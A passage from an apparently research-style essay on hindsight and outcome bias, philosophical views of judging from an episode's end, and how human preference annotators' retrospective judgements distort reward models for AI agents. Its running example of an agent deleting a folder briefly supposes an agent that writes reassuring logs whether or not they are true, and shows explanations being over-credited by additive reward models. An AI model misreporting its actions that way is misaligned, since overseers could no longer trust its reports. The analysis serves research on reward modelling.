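FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, also lists a failed attempt by Pinto from 2024. That study and the one by Seda and colleagues both examined depressive symptoms, and their results are described in nearly identical words. The two studies may have used the same sample, in which case the two failures count as one.

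Sample size explains part of the disagreement. If the 431 participants were spread evenly over five groups, as in Fischhoff's design, each group had about 86 people, and a difference between two groups would be significant only if d were at least about 0.30. The study could therefore easily have missed a small effect, but would probably have detected one of 0.60. Language, culture or how participants understood the instruction may explain the rest. People who are given the ending and then asked to ignore it may take this as a hint that it matters. The choice of story could matter too, since the Gurkha war produced almost no effect in Fischhoff's second experiment.

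The average effects in two older meta-analyses fall between the two recent results. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a d of about 0.35 with groups of equal size. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 252 effects from 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39, with a confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42.

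However, only 12 of those 95 studies were unpublished, so the average may be too high if researchers didn't publish failed experiments. Both meta-analyses also found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, while annotators judge something more like case histories. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones, so the neutral outcomes in the Brazilian study don't explain its weak result. Hindsight bias is probably real, but its size for a short story that people read once is uncertain.

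### Good decisions with bad endings

An annotator usually has to judge how well an agent acted, not how likely the result was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, describe two ways an outcome can affect this judgement. It can make people think the outcome had been likely, which is hindsight bias, and they then criticise the decision for ignoring the risk. It can also affect their view of the decision directly. To isolate this direct effect, Baron and Hershey told participants the probabilities.

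In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes him pain and keeps him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another the man dies. Participants rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

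In Experiment 1, 20 students each rated the decisions in 15 medical cases. Most of the cases formed pairs that differed only in the outcome, and the researchers placed the two cases in each pair far apart in the list. Decisions with good outcomes scored 0.70 points higher on average (p < 0.001). Students rated the decision with the good outcome higher in 44% of the pairs and the one with the bad outcome higher in 9%. They gave both decisions the same rating in 46%.

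Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count in such ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure. The seven still rated successes significantly higher than failures. Four students believed they had ignored the outcome, but their ratings differed by 0.29 to 1.43 points depending on how the cases ended.

Students might have suspected that a physician knew more than the story revealed, which would make the outcome reasonable evidence of the decision's quality. Baron and Hershey therefore used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel in Experiment 3. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of winning $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated the decision to take the $200 at 15.1 if he would have lost the gamble and 9.3 if he would have won. He received $200 in both cases, so even the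 outcome of the option he rejected affected the rating.

Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch later reported, in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, that outcome and hindsight had independent effects on evaluations of a decision. Correcting an annotator's view of the risks therefore might not remove outcome bias.

### The heart operation again

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case in a preregistered study, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. They analysed answers from 692 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant saw only one version of the story, in which either the physician or the patient made the decision and the operation either succeeded or failed. Participants had to answer questions about the story correctly, including the one about the 8% risk, before they could rate it.

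The last column gives the difference for the same case in Baron and Hershey's Experiment 1, on the same scale from −3 to 3.

| Who decided | Operation succeeded | Operation failed | Difference | Difference in 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 0.90 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.25 |

The effect was 1.10 standard deviations for the physician and 0.77 for the patient. This is strong evidence that the outcome matters in this story, but the study tested only one story.

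Participants also rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes) whether they should take the outcome into account. The four groups averaged between 4.13 and 4.49, so most people thought they should. Only 44 answered 1 or 2, and even they rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96), with d = 0.64 and a confidence interval from 0.21 to 1.08.

These answers differ greatly from those of the students in 1988. Participants answered the question after giving their ratings, so some may have been defending those ratings. Others may have taken "the outcome" to include the possible outcomes that the patient had to weigh before the operation. But if most participants thought that the result should count, their ratings don't show that they were unable to set it aside, because they had no reason to try. The ratings of the 44 who thought the outcome should not count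 are better evidence of such an inability, as are those of the seven students in the original study.

Nobody in either study rated the heart case without being told an outcome, which is how someone judging each step as it happened would rate it. We therefore can't tell whether the success raised people's opinion of the decision, the failure lowered it, or both.

Ratings of the physician also varied more after a failure (standard deviation 1.55) than after a success (0.84). Some people may have continued to defend the decision while others condemned it, so the average shift may not describe a typical person.

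### What weakens the effects

Fischhoff's second experiment showed that asking people to ignore an outcome may achieve little. Roese and Vohs recommend instead asking them to explain how things could have turned out differently, a method called "consider the opposite". In a study they describe, physicians learned a patient's symptoms and then the correct diagnosis. Those who had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less hindsight bias than those who did not, but they still showed some.

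Asking people to explain how something else could have happened can backfire if they have to give too many explanations. In several experiments, giving two explanations reduced hindsight bias more than giving ten. People who struggle to find a tenth explanation seem to conclude that the alternative was implausible. Roese and Vohs therefore advise stopping at two or three.

They call this method consistently effective, but Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was no smaller on average in studies that tried to reduce it. They grouped all such attempts together, so ineffective methods may have obscured the benefit of an effective one. Expertise does not reliably protect against hindsight bias either. The 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise to less bias, but the 2004 one, which defined expertise more strictly, found no relation. Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and others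 in which drawing attention to a decision-maker's intentions before the evaluation reduced outcome bias.

Recording a judgement before the outcome is known should also help, but only if people have the record in front of them when they look back. The people who made forecasts about Nixon's trips gave numerical estimates and still misremembered them.

Baron and Hershey's 1988 study offers indirect evidence that an earlier rating can anchor a later one. Many of their students said they remembered their rating of the matching case and repeated it regardless of the outcome. This could be why the outcome had less influence in 1988 than in the replication, where each person rated only one case. Its effect was about a third smaller for the physician's decision and 70% smaller for the patient's. But the 1988 figures come from only 20 people, and the rating they remembered had also followed an outcome,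 so repeating it may have carried over the bias from that outcome instead of preventing bias.

### How far back the outcome reaches

People who know the ending usually still think other outcomes were possible. In Fischhoff's first experiment, students who read that the British had won still gave the other outcomes a combined probability of almost 43%, and only 2.1% of all the students who read an ending gave it a probability of 100%. Aiyer and colleagues' participants still rated the decision to operate as more right than wrong, on average, when the patient died. These results show that the final viewpoint influences how people judge an earlier decision, but not that it completely replaces the earlier viewpoint.

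A partial shift also doesn't refute the idea that people judge from their final viewpoint. A person who knows that the patient died can still believe, from that viewpoint, that an operation with an 8% risk was a sensible choice.

Most of these studies concern a single decision with a single outcome. A few of Baron and Hershey's cases come slightly closer to a sequence, because a physician first orders a test and then treats the patient. Participants rate only the decision about the test. In one pair of cases from Experiment 1, the test is so inaccurate that the physician should treat a foot infection whatever the result. The result is negative, and the physician treats the infection anyway. Students rated the decision to order the test at 1.15 when the treatment worked and 1.20 when it failed, so the outcome made almost no difference.

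In two other pairs, the physician chooses a test to find out which of two diseases to treat, and treats the one it indicates. The patient then has an operation that succeeds or fails. Students rated the choice of test higher after a success than after a failure, by 1.23 points in one pair and 1.13 in the other. The outcome seems to have affected their judgement of an earlier step only if that step had helped to bring it about. This is weak evidence, since there were only 20 participants and three pairs of cases, but viewers of *The Sixth Sense* showed a similar pattern: they reinterpreted the scenes that the twist affected and left the others mostly unchanged.

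If annotators do the same, losing the project would lower their ratings of the deletion and of the careless check before it, but not of the sorting of the loose files. We still wouldn't know how these new ratings affect the overall verdict, because none of these experiments asked people to judge a long series of actions both step by step and as a whole. An annotator might think worse of the careless check and still base the agent's score on the good impression it had made up to then.

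## Whether judging from the end is a mistake

An outcome can sway even people who think it shouldn't count. This is an error if the outcome is irrelevant, but someone looking back often knows more than they did earlier, and using that knowledge isn't an error. Whether judging from the end is a mistake depends on what has changed by then. The watcher of the shared drive may have learned a fact or come to want something else, and someone who has been through a painful procedure may remember it as milder than it was.

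### When only beliefs have changed

Statisticians have two standard ways to estimate what was going on at one step of a sequence that they can't observe directly. Write s_t for the true situation at step t, o_1..t for everything observed up to that step, and T for the last step:

Filtering: P(s_t | o_1..t)

Smoothing: P(s_t | o_1..T)

Filtering uses only what had been seen by step t, while smoothing also uses what came later.

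A classroom example, which appears in *CPSC 422, Lecture 14* (2021), concerns someone who can't see the sky and infers the weather from whether a colleague brings an umbrella. The colleague brings one on 90% of rainy days and 20% of dry days, and each day has a 70% chance of the same weather as the day before. Rain and dry weather are equally likely at the start. On day 1 the colleague has an umbrella, so the filtered probability of rain that day is:

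0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.818

On day 2 there is no umbrella. If day 1 was rainy, the chance of this was 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31. If day 1 was dry, it was 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.59. The smoothed probability that it rained on day 1 is therefore:

0.818 × 0.31 / (0.818 × 0.31 + 0.182 × 0.59) = 0.70

If there had been an umbrella on day 2 as well, the probability of rain on day 1 would have risen from 0.82 to 0.88. Someone who still said 0.82 on the second evening would be ignoring evidence about the first day.

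Epidemiologists do the same with real data. Reports of COVID-19 cases arrive some time after the infections, so the count on a given day leaves out many people who already have the virus. *Bayesian data assimilation for estimating instantaneous reproduction numbers during epidemics* therefore uses later counts to revise estimates of how fast the virus was spreading on earlier days.

Smoothing gives the better estimate of what happened, provided the model is right. But someone who cancelled a picnic on day 1 had only the 0.82, so it would be unfair to judge their decision by the 0.70.

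The difference also matters for the shared drive. In the version where the agent checks only the folder's name and size, suppose that 90% of matches are true duplicates, that deleting a duplicate is worth +2, and that deleting the only copy is worth −4. When the agent acts, the expected value of the deletion is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4. If the project turns out to be gone, a watcher judging the deletion's effect on the drive should value it at −4, but a watcher judging the agent's decision should use 1.4 whatever the outcome. If losing the project were worse than −18, the expected value would be negative, and the deletion would be a bad decision even if the folder turned out to be a duplicate.

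People may not be able to smooth a whole sequence, because the set of past situations to revise grows with every step. *Retrospective Inference as a Form of Bounded Rationality* (FitzGerald, Penny and colleagues, 2020) proposes that people revise their beliefs about only a limited number of recent steps. In the paper's simulations, this made beliefs about the past more accurate than filtering did. It also helped the simulated learner work out the fixed rules of its environment, so looking back can be useful even to someone who has no interest in the past. The proposal is theoretical, but it implies that a surprise at the end of a long trajectory should change how annotators see the last few steps more than the first ones.

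### When an outcome is evidence about a decision

To judge a decision by what the decision-maker knew at the time, the judge has to find out what that was. Baron and Hershey distinguish between information that only the decision-maker had, information that only the judge has, and information that both share. In the original folder story, only the agent knew at first that it had compared the two folders, and the watcher could learn this only from the log at the end. The watcher's original score of −4 for the deletion was therefore unfair to the agent, even as a judgement of the decision alone.

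The outcome can be a clue when there is no such log. Baron and Hershey argue that it can properly affect what a judge believes about the decision-maker's information, but should play no direct role in judging the decision. If we know only that a space shuttle has blown up, we can reasonably suspect that someone decided badly. The outcome is no longer a clue when the judge already knows everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, as in the heart case.

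*Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, explains precisely when a bad outcome is evidence of a bad decision. If 75 of 100 good decisions turn out well and 75 of 100 bad decisions turn out badly, there are 100 bad outcomes, 75 of which follow bad decisions. Someone who learns only that the outcome was bad should therefore raise the probability of a bad decision from 50% to 75%. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the outcome is after a bad decision than after a good one, here 3 to 1. If it is equally likely after either, it is no evidence about the decision.

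The essay applies this to *Sherrod v. Berry*, a case in which a police officer shot an unarmed driver who had reached into his coat. Most of the appeal judges held that the absence of a weapon was irrelevant, because the jury must not have more information than the officer had when he fired. The dissenters replied that it could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer's description. Both sides wanted to judge the officer by what he saw, but they disagreed about whether a fact discovered later could help to establish what he saw. The dissenters have the better argument on that point, since an unarmed man is less likely to move as if he were drawing a gun.

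Hershey and Baron returned to the question in 1992, in *Judgment by Outcomes: When Is It Justified?* According to Lipshitz (1995), whose reply is also called *Judgment by Outcomes*, they criticised research in this area for not establishing that judging by outcomes is a bias. He objects that their criticism relies on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning that if A leads to B, and B has happened, then A must have happened.

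The objection is sound against anyone who concludes from a bad outcome that the decision was probably bad, without considering how common bad decisions are. If only 10% of decisions are bad and the other figures stay the same, then out of 1,000 decisions, 75 bad ones and 225 good ones turn out badly. A bad outcome therefore raises the chance that the decision was bad from 10% to 25%, so it is evidence of a bad decision, but the decision was still more likely good.

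A bad ending can also be much stronger evidence about an agent than a good one. Suppose a careful agent destroys the only copy of a folder once in 100 deletions, a careless agent does so once in 10, and a watcher initially thinks the two kinds of agent are equally likely. After a loss, the probability that the agent was careless is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%. After a harmless deletion, it is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%, barely below the initial 50%. The watcher may therefore be right to take a loss as a sign of carelessness, but would be wrong to take a harmless deletion as proof of care.

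### Adding up an experience

The way a painful episode ends usually reveals nothing new about the pain that came before. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish the pleasure or pain of each moment from an episode's *remembered utility*, how good or bad it seems afterwards, and its *total utility*, how good or bad it really was. They describe a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. If his judgement the next day determined how good each toaster was, the two would be equally good, even though one shocks him.

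They derive total utility from three axioms. First, adding a stretch of time that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant doesn't change the total. Second, making any moment better never lowers the total. Third, replacing one part of a sequence with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole. They prove that these axioms hold if and only if total utility ranks experiences by summing the pleasure or pain of each moment over time, rescaled if necessary. The total then depends only on how much time the person spends at each level of pleasure or pain, not on the order of the moments.

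The first two axioms are enough to show that extra pain can't improve an episode. In the cold-water experiment, most people chose to repeat the longer trial rather than the 60-second one. By the first axiom, adding 30 neutral seconds to the 60-second trial would leave its total unchanged. By the second, making those seconds mildly painful, as they were in the longer trial, can't raise the total. The longer trial therefore can't be the better one, however people remember it.

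One objection to adding up the ratings of separate moments is that moments affect one another. A strenuous walk is less appealing after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a computer. Kahneman and colleagues agree, but reply that the rating of each moment must already include this effect. Someone who has played tennis enjoys the walk less while walking, which lowers the sum. They treat memories the same way. A safari and the later evenings of slides and stories can form one extended outcome, so the pleasure of remembering counts when it occurs.

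The reply requires episodes whose ratings capture everything relevant and which are independent of the other episodes they might be combined with. *Back to Kahneman* (2024) argues that such episodes may be hard to find. Half a minute in cold water probably qualifies, but a year of medical treatment probably doesn't, because hope and fear about the result affect nearly every day of it. Kahneman and colleagues also limit their claim to cases where someone has already decided that pleasure and pain are the right standard.

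Even where the sum is the right standard, moment-by-moment ratings may be impractical. Broekharst, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Experienced Utility in the Context of Health Economic Evaluation*, compare four ways of measuring how people experience illness and treatment. They find a single retrospective assessment the most promising, partly because bodily measurements capture only the moment and many illnesses have no clear end on which to base a peak-end score. They concede that other people's opinions and the patient's own rationalisations can distort it. As a partial remedy, Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking separately how long the episode lasted and how it felt on average. Multiplying the two answers at least accounts for duration, which people otherwise neglect.

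### Adding pain for the sake of the memory

Prolonging a colonoscopy by a minute makes the procedure worse, but a doctor has some reason to do it if patients then remember the procedure more favourably and more of them return for a check that could save their lives. This is consistent with the theory of total utility, because total utility includes the later benefits, which may outweigh the extra discomfort.

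In *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, Armitage (2025) assesses the practice by the usual principles of medical ethics. He finds that it promotes health and makes fair use of resources, since treating disease early is cheaper and the extra minutes add little expense. He mainly objects that it doesn't respect the patient's autonomy. Patients would probably regard extra pain without immediate clinical benefit as significant, so a doctor who doesn't tell them about it prevents them from making an informed decision. The practice is also not a mere nudge, because people can't refuse something they don't know about.

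The practice may also breach the duty not to harm. Doctors sometimes defend harmful side effects by the doctrine of double effect, which permits an act with a foreseen bad effect if, among other conditions, the doctor doesn't intend that effect as a means. Here the doctor intends the pain as a means, because the mild pain at the end improves the memory. The doctrine also requires that nothing else could achieve the good effect, but Armitage points out other ways to bring patients back.

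Asking the patient first would remove most of the objection about autonomy, but nobody knows whether the method still works on patients who have been told how it works. A favourable verdict afterwards can't replace consent, because the hidden extra minute helped to produce that verdict.

### Whether the order of events matters

The strongest objection to judging a sequence by the sum of its moments comes from thinking about whole lives. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman (1991) asks whether a good life is just a string of good years. He imagines one life that begins in hardship and rises to success through hard work, and another that begins in privilege and declines into disappointment. Even if both lives contain the same sum of momentary well-being, most people think the rising one is better.

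He argues that an event's meaning depends on its place in a life story as well as its effect at the time. Two people might each have ten years of marital strife followed by contentment. One comes to regard those years as a dead loss, the other as the foundation of their later happiness. The years were equally bad in both lives, but they contribute more to the value of the second life. This resembles final-viewpoint judgement, but it changes only how much the early years contribute to the whole, not how miserable they were at the time.

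Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure and pain matter, suspect that judging from the end is a mistake. Daily Philosophy's *Happy Endings* compares Sally, who has the happier life in total, with Doris, whose life has the better shape. Doris is happier than Sally from the midpoint onwards, so readers who look mainly at the later years will overrate her life as a whole. Another chapter, *Well-Being and Time*, allows that a life's story matters, but only when it affects the person's experience. On that view, the couple who built on their bad years are better off only if thinking of those years as something they built on makes their later years happier.

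Velleman's defender can stipulate that the later years feel exactly the same in both marriages, and ask which life is better. Anyone who still prefers the second life rejects the view that a life's value is the sum of its moments. Others will see no difference and keep that view, and it is hard to think of an observation that would settle the dispute. The dispute matters less to the medical case, though. Nobody learns anything from the milder last minute of a colonoscopy or builds anything on it, so the value of a good story gives no reason to add it.

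Velleman does not give priority to the end either. Schechtman (2022) explains that he denies that living well requires people to put the perspective of their whole life above that of the present, or the reverse. The misery of the early years and their place in the story are both real, and neither cancels the other.

### When wants have changed

The watcher may instead have come to like an empty drive without learning anything new, as in the version of the story where the files are permanently lost.

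In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines that when he was young he wanted above all to be a poet, and that this desire didn't depend on his continuing to have it. He no longer wants to be one, although he hasn't decided that poetry is less worthwhile. Most people would say that the old desire gives him no reason to write poems now. But if a desire loses all its force because he doesn't have it now, the same seems to hold for desires he will have only in the future, and most people think it foolish to ignore those. Parfit uses this asymmetry between past and future desires to argue against the theory that a rational person gives equal weight to all parts of their life.

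Judging only from the end is awkward, since the final viewpoint is final only because the recording stops there. By next week the watcher may miss the old project, and the viewpoint used to judge the whole sequence will then be a past viewpoint like the others.

A desire that someone has since lost can still matter when we judge what happened while they had it, even if it gives them no reason to act now. It does seem absurd to make a man of fifty write poetry only because he wanted to as a boy. Similarly, the watcher may have no reason to try to recover the files, but the agent may still have destroyed something the watcher cared about at the time. Much depends on whether the wish was conditional. Losing interest settles the question if the watcher wanted the files kept only for as long as they cared about the project, but not if they wanted them kept regardless.

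R. Jay Wallace, in *The View from Here* (2013), explains how people can come to affirm something they had good reason to avoid. He takes up another of Parfit's examples, a girl of fourteen who decides to have a child. She has strong reasons to wait, and a child born later would have had a better start. Years later she loves the child she has, who would never have existed if she had waited, so she can't wish on balance that she had decided otherwise. Wallace argues that her love therefore commits her to affirming the decision as well.

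This seems to justify far too much. Almost everyone alive today owes their existence to wars and injustices that determined which of their ancestors met, and it seems wrong that being glad to be alive should commit them to affirming those events. Wallace accepts much of this conclusion, but he separates affirming a decision from thinking it justified. The girl's decision was wrong when she made it and remains wrong, even though she can't regret it. Similarly, a watcher who is now happy with the empty drive could say that they don't want the folder back but that the agent still shouldn't have deleted it.

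Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise for people whose values change, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). His theory concerns choices, and it tells people to maximise a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. Applied to the deletion, with a weight of α for the watcher at step 1 and 1 − α for the watcher at the end, it gives:

−4α + 2(1 − α) = 2 − 6α

A stepwise judge gives the earlier self all the weight (α = 1) and scores the deletion −4, while a final-viewpoint judge gives it none (α = 0) and scores the deletion +2. Equal weights give −1, and the deletion counts as harmful whenever α is more than a third. Although the formula resembles the one for λ, α concerns how much weight each self ought to have, while λ describes the share of a revision that reaches people's verdicts in practice.

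An average makes sense only if the selves use the same scale. Suppose the watcher becomes more emotional and starts giving every step twice the number they would have given before. The final +2 becomes +4, the equal-weight result rises from −1 to 0, and the later self gains influence just by using bigger numbers. Pettigrew defends such comparisons between selves. In a simple case, one could set the scale using steps the watcher hasn't changed their mind about. If sorting the loose files has gone from 1 to 2 for no reason, all the later numbers should be halved. This no longer works when someone's values have changed so thoroughly that no such steps remain.

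### Whether the change was a good one

Even a fair average across selves counts the judgment of whichever self exists at the end, however that self came about. All the arguments for trusting the final viewpoint hold only if the change that led to it was an improvement, or at least not a corruption.

With beliefs, smoothing relies on this assumption when it treats later observations as honest evidence. Suppose the folder had a 90% chance of being a duplicate, and the agent later logs that it was one. The probability rises to 100% if the agent writes such a log only when it is true, but stays at 90% if the agent would write the same log either way. A watcher who wrongly trusts the second kind of log becomes more confident without being better informed. Checking a backup might reveal the error, but asking the watcher how sure they feel won't.

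Wants can't be checked against a backup. In another of Parfit's cases, a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. He now thinks he has grown wiser, though his younger self would say he had been corrupted. Because he approves of his own view at both ages, his approval at either age is weak evidence that the view is right.

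Letting the earlier viewpoint overrule the later one would be just as wrong. Kahneman and colleagues mention people who learn to like coffee or acquire a passion for opera, and few would say that such people should go on judging opera as they did before they knew it. These changes differ from manipulation mostly in how they came about. One test is whether the person would have agreed in advance to the process that changed them, and another is whether they still stand by the result once they know how it happened. Neither test is conclusive, since people sometimes refuse in advance the experiences that would have done them most good, and a thorough enough manipulation would also make them stand by the result. But both tests require information about how the person got from the first viewpoint to the last, which a judgment made at the end doesn't contain.

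## What a reward model learns if annotators judge from the end

Fitting a reward model to annotators' preferences requires an assumption about how they chose, because the answer "I prefer A" doesn't include that information. The usual assumption is that annotators compare *partial returns*, the unweighted sums of the step rewards over each trajectory they saw, and that the Bradley–Terry rule converts the difference into the probability of choosing each trajectory.

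Reward models still commonly add up scores for individual steps. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons of simulated off-road drives. Their reward model scores each step, adds up the scores with a discount for later steps, and applies the Bradley–Terry rule to the difference between two clips' totals. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* calls this approach standard.

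The discount makes the sum less like human memory, because people who look back on an experience tend to give its ending extra weight. With the factor of 0.9 that Nayak and colleagues list, the tenth step of a clip counts only 0.39 times as much as the first. When the researchers added the learned reward to the programmed one, the share of drives that reached the goal without a collision still rose from 67.5% to 77.5%. But little that happens late in such a drive could change the meaning of an earlier turn.

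### Credit for the wrong step

Suppose that annotators do judge from the end, as Carroll and colleagues thought plausible. A routine step, such as sorting files, is worth 1 to them. A deletion is worth −4 while it remains unexplained and +2 once the agent has explained it. The explanation itself, in which the agent opens its log, is worth 3. They then score two trajectories as follows:

(delete, routine): −4 + 1 = −3

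(delete, routine, explain): 2 + 1 + 3 = 6

The trajectories differ only in the explanation, so a model that adds up fixed step rewards can account for the gap only by making the explanation worth 6 − (−3) = 9. Three of those points are for the explanation itself. The other six come from the annotators' new opinion of the deletion, but the model assigns them to the explanation because that is the step that changed their opinion.

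The error appears when the agent explains itself without having deleted anything. For (routine, explain), the model predicts 1 + 9 = 10, but the annotators give 1 + 3 = 4. The error is smaller if annotators only partly revise their judgement of the deletion. If λ is the share of the revision that is reflected in their verdict, the model assigns the explanation 3 + 6λ points, or 7.5 when λ is 0.75.

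An additive model also has trouble with stepwise annotators, but on a different trajectory. Each model learns from the first three rows of this table and predicts the last two.

| Trajectory | Final-viewpoint annotators | Additive model of them | Stepwise annotators | Additive model of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| routine | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| delete, routine | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| delete, routine, explain | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
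| routine, explain | 4 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| explain, delete, routine | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Stepwise annotators value the deletion at +2 if they have already read the explanation, so their verdict depends on the order of the steps. Order doesn't affect an additive model's score or, in this example, the verdict of final-viewpoint annotators.

Real data would contain explanations both with and without an earlier deletion, so the fitted value would be a compromise between the two cases. Suppose every comparison is between a trajectory and the same trajectory with an explanation added, and half of the comparisons involve a deletion. Final-viewpoint annotators choose the explained version with probability 0.9999 after a deletion (a gap of 9) and 0.953 otherwise (a gap of 3). The best single value for the explanation is about 3.7 points, which reproduces the average of these probabilities, 0.976. This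 is close to 3 because the probability barely changes with the size of the gap once it is near 1. If the annotators instead compared the explained deletion with a rival also worth 6, they would choose each half of the time, which would pull the value of the explanation up towards 9. The size of the error therefore depends on which trajectories people compare.

### Repairs, and data that would reveal the problem

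One repair is to include the relevant history in the description of each step. If the description records whether there is an unexplained deletion, the model can give an explanation 9 points when there is one and 3 when there isn't. More generally, let F be the verdict the annotator would give if the trajectory stopped at a certain point. The reward for each step can then be the change in F:

reward for step t = F(steps 1 to t) − F(steps 1 to t−1)

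For the explained deletion, F goes from 0 to −4, then −3, then 6, so the three rewards are −4, 1 and 9. They add up to 6, which is the right verdict. Rewards calculated this way would add up to the right verdict for any way of judging, including the peak-end rule. But it is hard to know which parts of the history matter, because the number of possible histories grows with every step.

This repair corrects the totals but doesn't recover what the annotators think of each step. At the end they value the deletion at +2 and the explanation at +3, but the rewards are still −4 and +9. The hidden-state model of Early and colleagues could learn the same numbers, although it describes a person who never revises an earlier judgement. A good fit from that model would therefore not show that people judge step by step.

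The other fix is to give the whole trajectory a single score without dividing it among the steps. The reward model can then represent any verdict, but the agent receives only one number after a long series of actions and has to learn which of them affected it.

The last two rows of the table suggest what data to collect. If an explanation adds more to the verdict after a deletion than after a routine step, the annotators are not adding up a fixed value for each step. If the verdict depends on whether the explanation comes before or after the deletion, they are not judging purely from the final viewpoint. Relief at reading the log could produce the same verdicts, so researchers would also need annotators to rate the deletion itself before and after reading the log.

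Asking annotators for their reasons might be an easier way to get some evidence of whether they judge from the end. Nayak and colleagues had annotators tick labels such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness" for the clip they preferred, and trained the reward model to predict the labels as well as the choice. Labels for the shared-drive example could include "the deletion did no harm" and "the ending was reassuring". But annotators would choose labels after making up their minds, and might pick whichever best justified their choice.

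### Regret and the situation at the end

A plain sum also leaves out the situations in which a clip starts and stops. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) describes two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for the wall, but the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the crash happens after it ends and the scrape lowers the second clip's return, but the researchers expect most people to prefer the second.

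They propose that annotators compare *regret*, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. If every action has a certain result, the formula is:

regret = V\*(start) − (Σ r + V\*(end))

Here Σ r is the partial return, and V\* is the total reward that the best behaviour could still collect from a given situation. A clip's ending matters because it determines what the agent can still achieve. In the first clip, the car is about to crash, so V\*(end) is very low and the regret is high.

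When chance plays a part, this formula counts luck as skill. Knox and colleagues therefore also give a general version, which compares each action's expected value with that of the best action available. In the earlier example, the agent deletes a folder after checking only its name and size, with a 90% chance that the folder is a duplicate. The deletion has an expected value of 1.4. Suppose leaving the folder alone is worth 0 and nothing else is at stake.

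| Result | Regret by the first formula | Regret by the general version |
|---|---|---|
| The folder was a duplicate | 1.4 − 2 = −0.6 | 0 |
| The project is gone | 1.4 − (−4) = 5.4 | 0 |

The first formula describes someone who judges by results, as people with outcome bias do. The general version describes someone who judges only the decision, which was the best one available in both cases. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question.

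Regret also has a theoretical advantage over partial return. Consider a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with an equal chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the win exceeds 10. Annotators who compare outcomes without error prefer a win to the safe option and the safe option to a loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11, so we can't tell from their answers whether the gamble is worth taking. We can tell if they compare regret, because they then prefer the gamble, won or lost, if it was the better decision. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret always identify a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one, while answers based on partial return sometimes don't.

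To test which model describes people better, the study collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants first learned the rules and dollar values of a game in which a van crosses a grid of 100 cells, earning $50 for reaching the destination and losing $50 for hitting a sheep. They then compared pairs of short clips.

The regret model predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the actual answer was typically given a probability of 57%, 54% and 50% respectively, so neither model predicted individual answers well. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to favour the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more between start and end, with rank correlations of about 0.3.

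The choice of model mattered most when there was little data. With 18 to 91 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model, and with 181 or more, both always did. The researchers had collected a second batch of preferences solely to help the partial return model, so the comparison was fairly favourable to it. Without that batch, that model produced worse driving than choosing actions at random.

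These results show that the situation at the end of a clip influences people's choices, but they don't show that people revise their opinion of earlier steps. In both versions of regret, the reward for a given action in a given situation is fixed. If two trajectories start in the same situation, run to the end of the task and involve no randomness, the regret model makes the same predictions as partial return. It therefore can't explain why an annotator's view of a finished trajectory would change after reading the log.

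### Expectations that look like hindsight

Regret assumes that annotators know what the best behaviour would be. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, drop this assumption and propose the *bootstrapped return*:

Σ r + V(s_T)

V(s_T) is the reward that the annotator expects to follow from the last situation, s_T. Unlike V\*, this estimate may be wrong.

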